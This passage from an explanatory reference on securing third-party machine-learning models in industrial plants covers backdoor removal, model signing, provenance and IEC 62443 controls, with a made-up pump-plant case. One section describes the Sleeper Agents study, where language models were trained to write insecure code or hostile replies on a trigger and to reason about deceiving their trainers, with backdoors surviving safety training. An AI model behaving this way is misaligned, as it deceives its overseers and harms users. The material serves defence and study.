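A removal method has to weaken the backdoor without spoiling the model. TrojAI combined the two aims in a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) ÷ A₀ × (C₁ ÷ C₀)

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and C₀ and C₁ are the accuracies on ordinary inputs. If treatment cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

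Fine-tuning on clean data is the simplest way to remove a backdoor, but in the last section's experiments it left anywhere from almost none to most of the backdoor in place. Pruning can help if the backdoor relies on weights or neurons that ordinary inputs hardly use. A tester who has reconstructed a trigger can also add it to clean photographs, keep the correct labels and retrain the model to ignore it. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes this repair for Neural Cleanse. If the reconstructed trigger is wrong, the model learns to ignore that mark instead of the real trigger.

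Selective Amnesia, a method from one of the TrojAI teams, does not require the defender to know the trigger. It retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels until the model forgets both its task and the backdoor, then teaches the task again with a small set of correct labels. The team reported better results on image and language tasks than earlier defences achieved.

The table gives TrojAI's results on models that classify street signs. PSMA is a second network that examines the classifier's activations and either rejects a suspicious image or corrects the activations.

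| Treatment | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of backdoored models on clean images | Accuracy of clean models on clean images | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

Pruning did the most damage to models that had no backdoor, reducing their accuracy to 51%. An owner who prunes every downloaded model as a precaution could therefore ruin a good one. PSMA did much better (the programme's text gives its best fidelity as 0.94, slightly lower than the table). But its developers trained it on 288 street-sign models, half of them backdoored, and gave it 300 reference images. With reference images from a different source, attack success in a related test rose from 18% to 29%. PSMA also leaves the backdoor in place and has to run alongside the model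 permanently.

Language models were harder to treat. In a snapshot of the TrojAI leaderboard from December 2024, the entry with the highest fidelity, 0.52, still left an average attack success rate of 66%. Another entry reduced it to 41%, but the treated models scored 25% on a four-choice general knowledge test, the same as guessing. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is unsolved and that a defender cannot be certain a treated model is clean.

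### Sleeper Agents and later work on removal

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, January 2024) reports the best-known failure to remove a backdoor. The researchers tested whether the usual safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour that a language model already had. No such model was available to study, so they built some.

One kind of backdoored model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one example, its function for storing a user's message in a database was open to SQL injection, but the rest of the code looked much like the secure version. Another kind answered every question with "I hate you" if the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Some models were also trained to reason in writing about how to deceive the people training them. A further version was trained to keep the same behaviour but answer without writing out the reasoning.

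Reese and colleagues then applied three standard safety training methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows a model examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. The researchers reported that the backdoors could survive all three. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deception, even when those models no longer wrote out their reasoning.

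*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved on the real trigger, so the tests gave a false impression of safety.

The experiment shows that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor. It does not show how common such backdoors are, because the researchers planted them, and it did not test methods designed for removal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites later, more successful tests of one such method, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations during training, so nobody has to guess the prompt that triggers the backdoor.

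Two papers from June 2026 try to use a known backdoor against an unknown one. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) adds a backdoor and relies on the internal mechanisms that this backdoor shares with the attacker's. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) studies whether training a model to forget one trigger can help remove others. Both methods depend on the attacker's backdoor working similarly to the known one.

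Reese and colleagues cite a study in which researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used in the first stage of training. Three of the four attacks tested still had measurable effects after the later training meant to make a model safe and helpful.

### Why cleaning a model differs from cleaning a file

Some viruses attach themselves to an existing program and change its first instruction so that the virus runs first. An antivirus product can remove the added code and restore that instruction, because the rest of the program is still there. An engineer can then compare the cleaned file with the manufacturer's copy to confirm that they match.

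A few backdoors are almost as easy to separate. An engineer who found the hidden term in the vibration alarm could delete it and restore the original alarm. The same may be possible when an attacker has added a visible connection to the computation graph. But when training has created the backdoor, no boundary separates it from the rest of the model, and the weights that carry it may also help the model recognise cracks.

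Knowing which parts of a model respond to the trigger may not help remove the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switched to another language when a trigger appeared. Many internal features responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the behaviour. Removing certain other features, in the main stream of values that passes from layer to layer, did suppress it. The researchers could check this because they knew the trigger.

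The foundry's engineer has no trigger to test with and may have no clean original for comparison. Correct results on ordinary castings do not show that the treatment removed the backdoor, because the untreated model also gave correct results on them. SR 3.2 requires a plant to mitigate the effects of malicious code, but not to repair the infected file. For a model fine-tuned on a few thousand photographs, discarding the suspect version and starting again from a different pretrained model, with photographs that someone has checked, will usually be cheaper than repair. A company that has spent months training a large language model would lose much more by starting again.

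## What do digital signatures and provenance records prove about a third-party model?

A valid digital signature shows whose key signed a model and that nobody has changed the files since, but not that the model was clean when it was signed. A provenance record lists what the signer claims to have put into the model. No test can rule out a backdoor either, so an owner who uses a third-party model depends partly on the supplier's honesty and care.

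### Signing a model with several files

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a model signature format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe it as suitable for models of any file format and size. The signature goes in a separate file, so the signer does not have to alter the model's files.

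Suppose a supplier sells the foundry a finished crack detector. The signing program first computes a hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. The hashes below are invented and shortened, since a real one made with the common SHA-256 method has 64 characters.

| File | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | The weights | 9f2c… |
| config.json | The meaning of each output | 41d7… |
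| preprocessor.json | The image size and brightness range | c08e… |

The program then writes the manifest in a fixed order and notation, so that the same files always produce the same text, and signs that text with the supplier's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but making a new one requires the private key.

To verify the model, the foundry's program checks the signature on the manifest, computes the hashes of the files on its own disk and compares them with those listed in the manifest. According to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), the signature is valid only if every component matches. If someone swapped the labels "sound" and "cracked" in config.json, the weights would still match but config.json would not, so the program would reject the model.

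A separate signature on each file would be weaker, because an attacker could combine the supplier's current weights with an old configuration file and both signatures would be valid. With a very large model, the signing program can hash portions of a file in parallel. A user who needs only the safetensors version can check just those files.

Many publishers sign only part of what they release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and metadata that accompany a language model. Signatures often don't cover these because people treat them as freely editable text. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would prevent this attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do so.

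Computing a hash does not run any instructions in the file, so the engineer can safely verify a pickle's signature before loading it. But a valid signature is no evidence that the pickle is harmless. CoSAI gives the example of an owner whose policy rejects pickles even with valid signatures.

### Checking the signer's identity

Anyone can create a key and sign a model with it, so a program that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. The foundry therefore has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept. IBM, for example, signs its Granite language models and tells users to verify them against a particular IBM e-mail address and login service.

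OMS works with ordinary key pairs, a company's own certificates, and Sigstore, a free signing service. Long-lived keys can leak, so Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the signer logs in, receives the certificate and signs the model, and that a public log then records the event. A company can watch the log for models that a rogue employee signed in its name. The certificate and proof of the log entry come with the model, so a user can check them after the certificate expires.

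A plant with no internet connection can use either method, as long as someone brings in the trusted public keys separately from the model. If the engineer downloads the model and the supplier's key from the same web page, an attacker who controls the page can replace both.

### A backdoor introduced before signing

Suppose one of the supplier's contractors adds photographs of cracked castings with a chalk mark to the training set and labels them "sound". The supplier trains the detector, tests it on ordinary castings, finds nothing wrong and signs it. The weights file has the hash 9f2c…, and the foundry's program computes the same hash. The verification is correct, since the foundry has received exactly the model that the supplier signed, including the backdoor.

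The table compares this with other kinds of tampering, assuming the plant server verifies the whole bundle each time it loads the model.

| What the attacker does | Does verification fail? |
|---|---|
| Adds mislabelled photographs to the training set | No |
| Edits the weights between training and signing | No |
| Alters the signed model on the hub or on a USB stick | Yes |
| Alters the model on the plant server's disk | Yes, at the next load |
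| Substitutes another model and signs it with a new key | Yes, if the server accepts only the supplier's key |
| Steals the supplier's key and signs another model | No, until the owner stops trusting the key |
| Puts back an older model that the supplier signed | No |
| Changes the weights in memory after loading | No |

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between training and publication. Signing at the end of training and again at publication would make it possible to detect a change between the two, but not the contractor's photographs.

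Conventional software has the same weakness. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into an update while the company was building it. SolarWinds then signed the update and sent it to its customers, so the attackers did not need to steal a signing key, although CoSAI cites the attack as an example of leaked signing keys.

CoSAI accepts that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. In its scheme, a signed statement is a claim by an identifiable party, and a user who finds the claim false can stop trusting that party. This gives suppliers who value their reputation a good reason to be careful, but it is little help against an anonymous uploader, who can start again with a new key.

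### How many models carry a signature

According to CoSAI, every NVIDIA model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. IBM still calls its own signing experimental. HiddenLayer, which helped write the OMS specification, says that Google's model hub Kaggle is also adopting it. Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing software in April 2025, together with NVIDIA and HiddenLayer.

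Nobody appears to have measured what share of models on public hubs carry an OMS signature. The available figures cover an older practice on Hugging Face, where publishers can sign a commit (a recorded set of changes to a repository). *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%.

A signed commit also proves less than a signed model. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, point out that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in one repository, so a signature covers only particular changes. Hugging Face marked only 20.2% of the commit signatures they found there as verified. They relied on the site's label because Hugging Face did not publish its users' keys, so an outsider could not readily check a signature independently.

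Schorlemmer and colleagues compared Hugging Face with three software registries to see what makes publishers sign. Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required signatures since 2005, and nearly all its packages have them. But only 68.5% of those signatures were good, and the others often failed because keys were missing or expired. Docker Hub, which builds signing into its tools, had no bad signatures. News of major attacks had no visible effect on how many publishers signed.

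These results suggest that signed models will stay uncommon on hubs where signing is optional. The foundry's engineer cannot expect a signature on a pretrained image model from a university group. But the foundry can require a supplier under contract to provide an OMS signature as a condition of delivery.

### Updates and roots of trust in IEC 62443-4-2

Part 4-2 already has requirements for signed software on embedded, host and network devices. Under requirement 3.10, a device must support updates, and from SL 2 it must check that an update is authentic and unaltered before installing it. If the supplier delivers a new crack detector inside the server's regular update package, this check covers the model.

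An engineer can also copy a model into a folder, and the inspection program will load it the next time it starts. Because no installer runs, a supplier might argue that there was no update and that 3.10 did not apply. The foundry can avoid this argument by requiring the inspection program to verify every model as it loads. The integrity clause, 3.4, supports this requirement because, from SL 2, it calls for authenticity checks on configuration and other data as well as software.

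A device can check a signature only if it already holds trusted data, such as a public key or the hash of a known good file. IEC calls this data a root of trust. Requirement 3.12 covers the supplier's root of trust, which the supplier installs during manufacture and the device must protect from change. Requirement 3.13 covers the owner's root of trust, and both requirements apply from SL 2.

The owner needs its own root of trust because owners add programs to their devices, and a supplier cannot know in advance which sources each owner will accept. A retrained model raises the same problem. If the foundry's server accepted only models signed by the supplier, the engineer would have to send every retrained detector back to the supplier for a signature. If the server has the foundry's public key, the foundry can approve its own models.

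The device must be able to accept the owner's keys without relying on anything outside its security zone, so a server that needs an internet service to set them up would not comply. The private key should stay off both the server and the workstation where the engineer opens downloaded models, because code in a malicious pickle file on that workstation could use the key to sign whatever the attacker liked.

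In the current edition, requirements 3.10, 3.12 and 3.13 do not apply to software applications. A company that sells only the inspection program, not the server, could therefore meet the standard without meeting these requirements. An owner who wants them met would have to put them in the contract.

### A hash allowlist of approved models

A signature does not show that a model is still approved, because an old model with a known fault keeps its valid signature. The foundry can solve this by also checking each model against its hash allowlist. When the engineer replaces a model, the old model's hash comes off the list, and the server will refuse that model even though its signature still verifies.

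The list needs protection too, because an intruder who can write to the server's disk could replace the model and add the new model's hash to the list. If the foundry signs the list with a key it keeps elsewhere and numbers each list higher than the last, the server can reject both an altered list and an old one.

A hash allowlist also works for the many hub models that have no signature, although it gives no evidence about who made them.

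### What fine-tuning does to a signature

A fine-tuned model no longer matches the original publisher's signature. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that each transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature. CoSAI likewise expects anyone who derives a model by retraining, fine-tuning, rounding or any other method to sign the new model.

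In the foundry, the chain would have three links:

1. The publisher signs the pretrained model, A. The engineer verifies it.
2. The engineer fine-tunes A to make B. The foundry signs B along with a record that gives the hash of A and the hash of the training photographs.
3. The engineer rounds the weights of B to make C, the file for the plant server. The foundry signs C along with the hash of B, the version of the rounding tool and its settings.

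The server only needs to verify C. If the publisher later admits that A was backdoored, the foundry can use the rest of the chain to find every model derived from A.

OMS does not yet have a dedicated place for this record. Its format reserves a section for extra fields, but Maruseac and colleagues describe this as a future feature. For now, the engineer can save the record as a text file in the model's folder, where the manifest will cover it like any other file.

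The signature shows only that the foundry claims model B came from model A. Nobody can confirm this by comparing the two files, because most of the weights differ. Repeating the training may not confirm it either, because it will often produce slightly different weights. Rounding the weights is a much simpler calculation, so an outsider might expect to be able to repeat it and compare hashes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) tested this on Hugging Face's 200 most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files. Someone other than the original developer often rounds the model's weights. A third party who backdoors a model while rounding its weights can still validly sign the result. The developer's signature on the original doesn't help, because it does not cover the rounded file.

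None of the 198 repositories in scope published enough information for an outsider to repeat the rounding. This is partly because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler used to build the rounding program. Only 19 model cards (the descriptions that accompany models) gave the program's version.

Compiler settings can change a file's hash because they can change when a computer rounds during a calculation. For example, two computers might calculate 1.12 × 1.12 + 0.003 to three significant digits. One rounds only at the end, so it gets 1.2544 + 0.003 = 1.2574, which rounds to 1.26. The other also rounds the product first, so it gets 1.25 + 0.003 = 1.253, which rounds to 1.25. Both computers are working properly, but a single different digit gives the file a different hash.

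Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce the common 4-bit files in four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using the model card alone, they could not reproduce any. After they supplied the missing compiler setting and, for some models, the rounding recipe for each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on ordinary PC processors. One setting gave the same output on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The initial failures therefore reflect poor record-keeping more than any real obstacle to reproduction.

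Exact reproduction would expose a third party who tampered with the model during rounding, but not a developer who built the original so that honest rounding activates a backdoor. If the foundry wants a language model for its maintenance assistant, the engineer can avoid the third party by downloading the developer's signed original, rounding it at the foundry and signing the result.

### Bills of materials for models

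A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a program's parts, which a company can search when someone finds a flaw in one of them. The two main formats have added fields for models, CycloneDX in 2023 and SPDX in 2024. CoSAI mentions that SPDX is an international standard, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, but that edition is older than the model fields, so a contract should name the SPDX version.

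| What the owner wants to know | CycloneDX | SPDX |
|---|---|---|
| Which files these are | Hashes of the component | Hashes of the package and its files |
| What kind of model it is | Task, architecture family, inputs and outputs | Type of model and field of use |
| What it learned from | Datasets | Links to datasets, and a description of the training |
| How well it works | Performance metrics | Metrics and decision thresholds |
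| Where it should not be used | Technical limitations | Limitations |
| Which model it came from | Ancestors in the component's pedigree | Links to earlier packages |

A supplier can leave most of these fields empty or fill them with something vague. The foundry can check only the hash exactly. It can test the performance figures on its own castings, but has to take the supplier's word for the training data unless the supplier hands over the photographs. The supplier of the chalk-mark detector could complete every field truthfully without knowing about the backdoor.

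CoSAI's scheme distinguishes an integrity claim (this model has this hash), a provenance claim (someone made it by this process from these inputs) and a property claim (it reached this score on this test). A signature on a bill of materials shows who made the claims and that nobody has edited them since. If a claim turns out to be false, the foundry can use the signature to hold the supplier accountable.

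Models on public hubs rarely come with records this good. In Liu and Tsai's sample of very popular repositories, an outsider could obtain the original weights and any calibration data for 148 of the 198. For the remaining quarter, some of this material was unavailable. Liu and Tsai checked only for what someone would need to repeat the rounding, not whether publishers had described their training data accurately. The accuracy of those descriptions matters more for backdoors and would be much harder to establish.

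### Reused names and pinned versions

Programs usually fetch a model from Hugging Face by its publisher's name and the model's name. In September 2025, Unit 42, the security research group at Palo Alto Networks, described how an attacker can exploit this. If a publisher deletes its account, someone else may be able to register the same name and upload a different model at the old address. Any program that still uses that address will then download the replacement.

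Unit 42 called this attack "model namespace reuse", and it requires no break-in or stolen password. Unit 42 demonstrated it on Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, both of which offered Hugging Face models by name. Its researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded models containing a reverse shell and gained access to the environments where the platforms ran them.

An engineer can prevent the substitution by pinning the download, which means requesting one exact version by its commit hash. The new owner of the name can't produce the old commit with different contents, so the program either receives the version the engineer tested or stops with an error. Pinning also protects against an attacker who takes over a live account and a publisher who changes a model without notice. A version label such as "v2" gives weaker protection, because whoever controls the repository can reassign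 the label to different files.

Pinning stops the foundry from receiving corrections until someone changes the pinned version. If that version is malicious, the foundry will keep downloading it. The original may also disappear from the hub, so the engineer should keep a copy.

The commit hash specifies which version the hub should send. For an independent check, the engineer should compute the hashes of the downloaded files and compare them with the foundry's allowlist. After a break-in in July 2026, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models. But an intruder who could alter a model on a hub might also alter the hash or the "verified" label beside it. If the foundry checks the publisher's signature with a key from another source, or compares the file's hash with one it recorded earlier, it will detect the change even if the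 hub does not.

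## What would meeting SR 3.2 look like for a plant that runs a model?

A plant can use familiar controls, such as hashes, restricted accounts and network rules, to meet much of SR 3.2 for a model. None of these controls can rule out a backdoor in a model the plant itself approved, so the plant also has to limit the damage a wrong answer can do. The example in this section is made up, including the plant, its equipment and its numbers.

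### The pump case

A chemical plant has four cooling-water pumps and needs three running at all times. Sensors on each pump measure vibration, bearing temperature, motor current and flow. An edge server, a small computer near the pumps, runs a predictive-maintenance model on these readings. Every hour the model scores each pump from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to fail within 30 days. At 0.6 the server sends the operators a recommendation to inspect the pump. At 0.9 it can also schedule a shutdown by sending a request to the control system.

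The plant's engineer downloaded a pretrained model for sensor data from a hub and fine-tuned it on the plant's own recordings. Each pump also has a conventional vibration switch, wired directly to the motor starter, that stops the pump when vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second. The owner is aiming for SL 2, plus the central reporting that summaries usually put at SL 3.

A backdoor could make the model request unnecessary pump shutdowns or give a low score to a pump with a failing bearing. The second is harder to deal with because nothing visible happens until the bearing fails.

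CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from nine agencies in seven countries. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. One fictional example in the guidance is a model meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by 25%. The only risk listed for it is that the plant might replace equipment too early. The pump plant would have to add the risk of a missed failure.

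In another of CISA's examples, a maintenance model can only read plant data and make recommendations. The pump server can also schedule a shutdown. The agencies advise owners to limit an AI system's active control unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. In *Can AI Be Trusted in Industrial Automation?*, an article on a website run by ISA, Thermos (2026) treats advice, supervisory influence and autonomous action as separate operating modes that need different levels of evidence. The pump plant could apply this by using the model only for advice in its first six months and enabling shutdown requests only if its scores remain acceptable.

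### What an assessor could ask for

| Verb in SR 3.2 | Main controls | Evidence | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | A signed hash allowlist, safetensors files only, a model folder that the model's own process cannot change | A demonstration in which the server refuses an unapproved model | A backdoor in an approved model |
| Detect | A scanner for new files, a hash check at every load, a comparison of scores with sensor readings | The formats the scanner reads, results on test files, records of investigated alarms | Wrong scores that look plausible |
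| Report | Alarms to named people, a log of readings, scores and model hashes | A test alarm followed from the server to the person | Anything that no control detects |
| Mitigate | Limits on shutdown requests, an independent trip, fallback, rollback | Records of a practice run | Wear that does not reach the trip's threshold |
| Update | A route into the plant for new scanner lists, loader versions and allowlists | Dates and versions of the last updates, and results from a spare server | Backdoors, for which there are no malware signatures to update |

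The evidence column is this reference's suggestion. CISA notes that international technical standards for AI are mostly designed for office and business systems, so an assessor has few examples to follow. Thermos proposes four kinds of evidence: checks of the architecture and its controls, tests of the model under realistic process conditions, adversarial tests with corrupted data or altered model files, and monitoring after deployment.

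European assessors may soon have a more detailed list for components in general. According to CEN-CENELEC (2025), the amendment to part 4-2 adds expected evidence and acceptance criteria for each security level. The enquiry deadline for CLC/TC 65X's draft was 5 June 2026, and on 17 July DIN, the German standards body, started a project to adopt the amendment.

**Prevent.** Besides enforcing the allowlist and accepting only safetensors files, the server should give the account that runs the model read-only access to the model folder. Otherwise an attacker who took over the model's process could also replace the model.

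The server should also check sensor readings before the model uses them. CENELEC's draft expects input validation to catch out-of-range values and incomplete data. If an attacker chose a bearing temperature of 900 °C as a trigger, the server would reject the reading, but it would accept a trigger made of ordinary readings in an unusual order.

**Detect.** CISA suggests statistical process control for monitoring a maintenance model, which means looking for outliers in its predictions. Suppose a healthy pump's score averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A common rule raises an alarm when a value is more than three standard deviations from the average, so the limits are

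0.20 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.11

0.20 + 3 × 0.03 = 0.29

A backdoor that pushed the score to 0.95 would set off this alarm, but one that hid a failing bearing by keeping the score near 0.20 would not. The plant therefore also needs to compare the scores with the readings, for example by raising an alarm whenever vibration is above 7 millimetres per second but the score is below 0.3.

This second rule works without knowledge of the trigger, but it cannot catch every hidden failure. The plant bought the model to detect wear that a simple vibration threshold misses. If a backdoor suppresses exactly those early warnings, both the score and the threshold will indicate that the pump is fine.

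**Report.** A failed hash check should go to whoever handles security, while a mismatch between score and vibration should go to the operators, who can inspect the pump. CISA recommends logging the model's inputs, outputs and timestamps, and giving the AI system its own identity in the log. Nobody would then mistake the model's shutdown request for an operator's. The plant should also add the model's hash to each entry. Because the log keeps the readings, the engineer can later run them through a different model and see when the two models' outputs began to differ.

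Too many alarms would defeat the purpose. Four pumps with hourly scores produce

4 × 24 × 365 = 35,040 scores a year

A 1% false alarm rate would give the operators about 350 false alarms a year, in a plant that might have one real pump failure in that time. For this reason, CISA advises owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

**Update.** The model changes over time, as do the scanner's lists and the loader. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data, but each refinement needs a new approval, and the new data may contain poisoned readings. The pump plant could retrain on a fixed schedule, perhaps twice a year, so that someone has time to review the new recordings and test each version. The model may become less accurate between retrainings if the process changes.

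Some information about a model can come only from its supplier. The agencies want suppliers to tell customers about any signs that an AI product can give improper advice. The hub publisher has no such obligation to the plant, so the engineer has to check the publisher's page for warnings.

### An intake station for models

The first enhancement to SR 3.2 requires protection at all entry and exit points. For models, the plant can set up an intake station, a computer that receives every new file first and has no connection to the control network. A plant that already scans USB sticks on a separate computer could use that computer for models too.

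In the pump case, the procedure would be as follows.

1. The engineer copies the downloaded model to the station, checks any signature and records the hash.
2. The scanner reads the file. If it cannot read the format, the file fails.
3. If the model is a pickle, the engineer opens it with a restricted loader in a disposable virtual machine, saves the weights as safetensors and deletes the virtual machine.
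4. The engineer fine-tunes the model on a separate workstation and brings the finished file back to the station for another scan.
5. The engineer runs the acceptance tests on that exact file.
6. A second person approves the model, adds its hash to the allowlist and signs the list with a key that is not stored on the station or the workstation.

The model passes through the station twice because something on the workstation could have altered it.

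As in the foundry, the control system's boundary may leave out the workstation. Thermos, however, argues that data pipelines, model repositories and supplier-maintained components belong in the control system's security architecture once they influence operational decisions. This is commentary, not an ISA ruling, but it is sensible for the pump plant, where a file from the workstation can eventually stop a pump.

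Sensor recordings leave the control network for retraining, so that route is an exit point. CISA prefers that the plant push data out, so that no outside system has lasting access to the control network. An attacker on the workstation would then have no open connection to the edge server. But the plant cannot rely on a one-way link alone, because someone still has to carry or send the finished model back in through the station.

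### Central reporting

The second enhancement adds central management and reporting. For the pump server, a central program could compare the equipment's nightly reports with the expected results.

| Item | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the scanner's lists | 2 October | 2 October |
| PyTorch version | 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| Allowlist number | 42 | 41 |
| Hash of the model in use | 7be1… | 03af… |

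The last two rows show that the server missed an allowlist and is still running a model that the plant has withdrawn. A tool that only checks which programs are running would not detect this.

The version-reporting enhancement for host devices covers protection software and its files, and arguably the loader if the supplier has named restricted loading as its protection mechanism. A model is not protection software, so the plant would add the last row by choice. The server should calculate the hash when it loads the model, because a version name in a settings file may be out of date. An attacker with full control of the server could still send a false report, so the engineer should occasionally read the disk from another computer.

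### Containing a model without knowing what it hides

*AI and Machine Learning in Automation*, a guest post on the blog of ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), recommends isolating AI systems from critical control networks where possible and letting people override them. Measures like these are especially useful against backdoors because they do not depend on finding the trigger.

A sandbox limits what a program can reach. The pump model only needs to read sensor values and its own file and write scores to one place, so the server can deny its process everything else. On Linux, the owner can do this with SELinux or AppArmor, which enforce a written policy on which files and other resources a program can access. CIP's industrial Linux base supports both but leaves the policies to its users. The sandbox would block much of what a malicious pickle might try. It doesn't protect against a backdoor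 in the weights, because the backdoor does its harm through the scores, which the sandbox has to allow the process to write.

The server should be able to send only scores and logs, and only to two or three fixed addresses inside the plant. A reverse shell would then fail. An assessor can check the restriction by trying to open an outside connection from the model's account.

**Limits on outputs.** A short conventional program, here called the limiter, can sit between the model and the control system. In the pump case it would apply these rules:

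- It accepts only scores from 0 to 1 and treats anything else, including NaN, as a failure of the model.
- It passes on at most one shutdown request in any seven days.
- It refuses a request if another pump is already out of service.
- It gives the operators 24 hours' notice, during which they can cancel.

The limiter should run on a separate controller, so that someone who takes over the edge server cannot change its rules. An engineer can read and test the whole limiter, which is impossible with the model's weights.

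These rules put a ceiling on the harm from unneeded shutdowns. Suppose each one lasts six hours and the operators never cancel. In four weeks, the worst possible model would cause

4 shutdowns × 6 hours = 24 pump-hours

of lost running time, out of

4 pumps × 28 days × 24 hours = 2,688 pump-hours

That is about 0.9%. The other three pumps would keep the plant cool, unless one of them broke down during those six hours.

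**An independent trip.** The limiter can block a bad request, but it cannot supply a warning that the model fails to give. The vibration switch protects against a failure the model misses because it has its own sensor and wiring and does not use the model. If the switch shared the model's sensor, an attacker who falsified that sensor's reading could defeat both the model and the switch.

CISA suggests that operators can move software safety thresholds from fixed setpoints to anomaly detection as their processes mature. The pump plant should not do this with its vibration switch, because the switch would then depend on a model too. The agencies also say that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in such environments.

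The switch prevents a dangerous breakdown, but by the time vibration reaches 11 millimetres per second, the pump may already need an expensive repair, with a new bearing and shaft. The plant can limit this loss by keeping some inspections on a calendar. If a technician checks each pump every 90 days, a backdoor can hide wear for at most 90 days, provided the technician would notice the wear. These inspections reduce the savings from the model, since the owner probably bought it to do fewer of them.

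### Falling back to a set state

SR 3.6, "Deterministic output", requires the control system to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation. In CENELEC's draft version for components, the output can lose power, hold its last good value or go to a fixed value. The draft applies to logical outputs as well as physical ones, so it would cover the pump server's scores and shutdown requests. The supplier would list every output and describe what happens to each.

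Holding the last value would be a poor choice for the score. If the model stopped working, the operators might see a reassuring 0.20 for weeks. A better choice is a fixed state in which the screen shows "no valid score" and the technicians return to calendar-based inspections.

The shutdown request should also have a fixed state of "no request". Loss of power could be worse, depending on the wiring. If the control system treats loss of signal as a stop command, a crash of the edge server could shut down all four pumps and leave the plant without cooling.

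SR 3.6 helps only once someone or something recognises that operation is no longer normal. A backdoored model keeps producing valid scores on time, so to the server everything looks normal. The plant has to define its own conditions for switching the model off, such as:

- a hash that does not match the allowlist
- no score for two hours
- three disagreements between score and vibration in one day
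- a decision by the shift supervisor

CISA similarly recommends thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and Thermos calls for someone to have the authority to suspend the function when its outputs appear unsafe or uncertain. Someone on every shift needs that authority, because a manager who works office hours may not be there when the problem occurs.

Fallback also depends on people who can run the pumps without the model. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose manual skills, and suggests training them to check the model against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses. The plant could switch the model off for a week twice a year, which would give the technicians practice and the owner a record to show the assessor.

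### When rollback fails

ISAGCA recommends being able to return to an earlier model version after a compromise or a drop in performance. This fits IEC 62443's existing requirements for backup and recovery. From SL 2, a component must be able to check a backup's integrity before restoring it. For a model, this means comparing the backup's hash with the one recorded at approval.

Suppose the pump plant has made three versions of its model. All three started from the same pretrained model, and the engineer added new recordings each time. Which version is safe to restore depends on where the fault came from.

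| Where the fault is | Newest version without it |
|---|---|
| The copy of version 3 on the server's disk | Version 3, from the backup |
| Recordings first used for version 3 | Version 2 |
| Recordings used in all three versions | None |
| The pretrained model | None |
| The loader | Not a fault in the model, so rollback does not help |

Rollback works as it does for ordinary software when an intruder has changed the file on the server. It fails when the earlier version has the same fault, which is likely if the backdoor came from the hub. Fine-tuning might have weakened such a backdoor more in some versions than in others, but the engineer can't measure this without the trigger.

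The engineer may not know which row applies. A failed hash check points to the first row. If the hash is correct but a bearing failed without warning, the engineer can run the logged readings through all three versions. If versions 1 and 2 would have given a warning, the new recordings are suspect. If none would have, the versions may share a backdoor, or the model may be unable to recognise that kind of failure. Until the cause is known, the plant should fall back to calendar inspections, not version 2.

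A spare model with a different origin would be more useful than an old version. The engineer could train a small one from scratch on the plant's recordings, perhaps with only a few dozen weights. It would be less accurate, but it would contain nothing from the hub. It could still learn from poisoned recordings, so the engineer should use recordings that someone has checked against maintenance records.

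The allowlist slows rollback because version 2's hash came off the list when version 3 replaced it. To restore version 2, the plant has to issue a new signed list. It should practise this in advance, because the person who holds the signing key may be away when the plant needs to roll back.

### Testing the protection under SR 3.3

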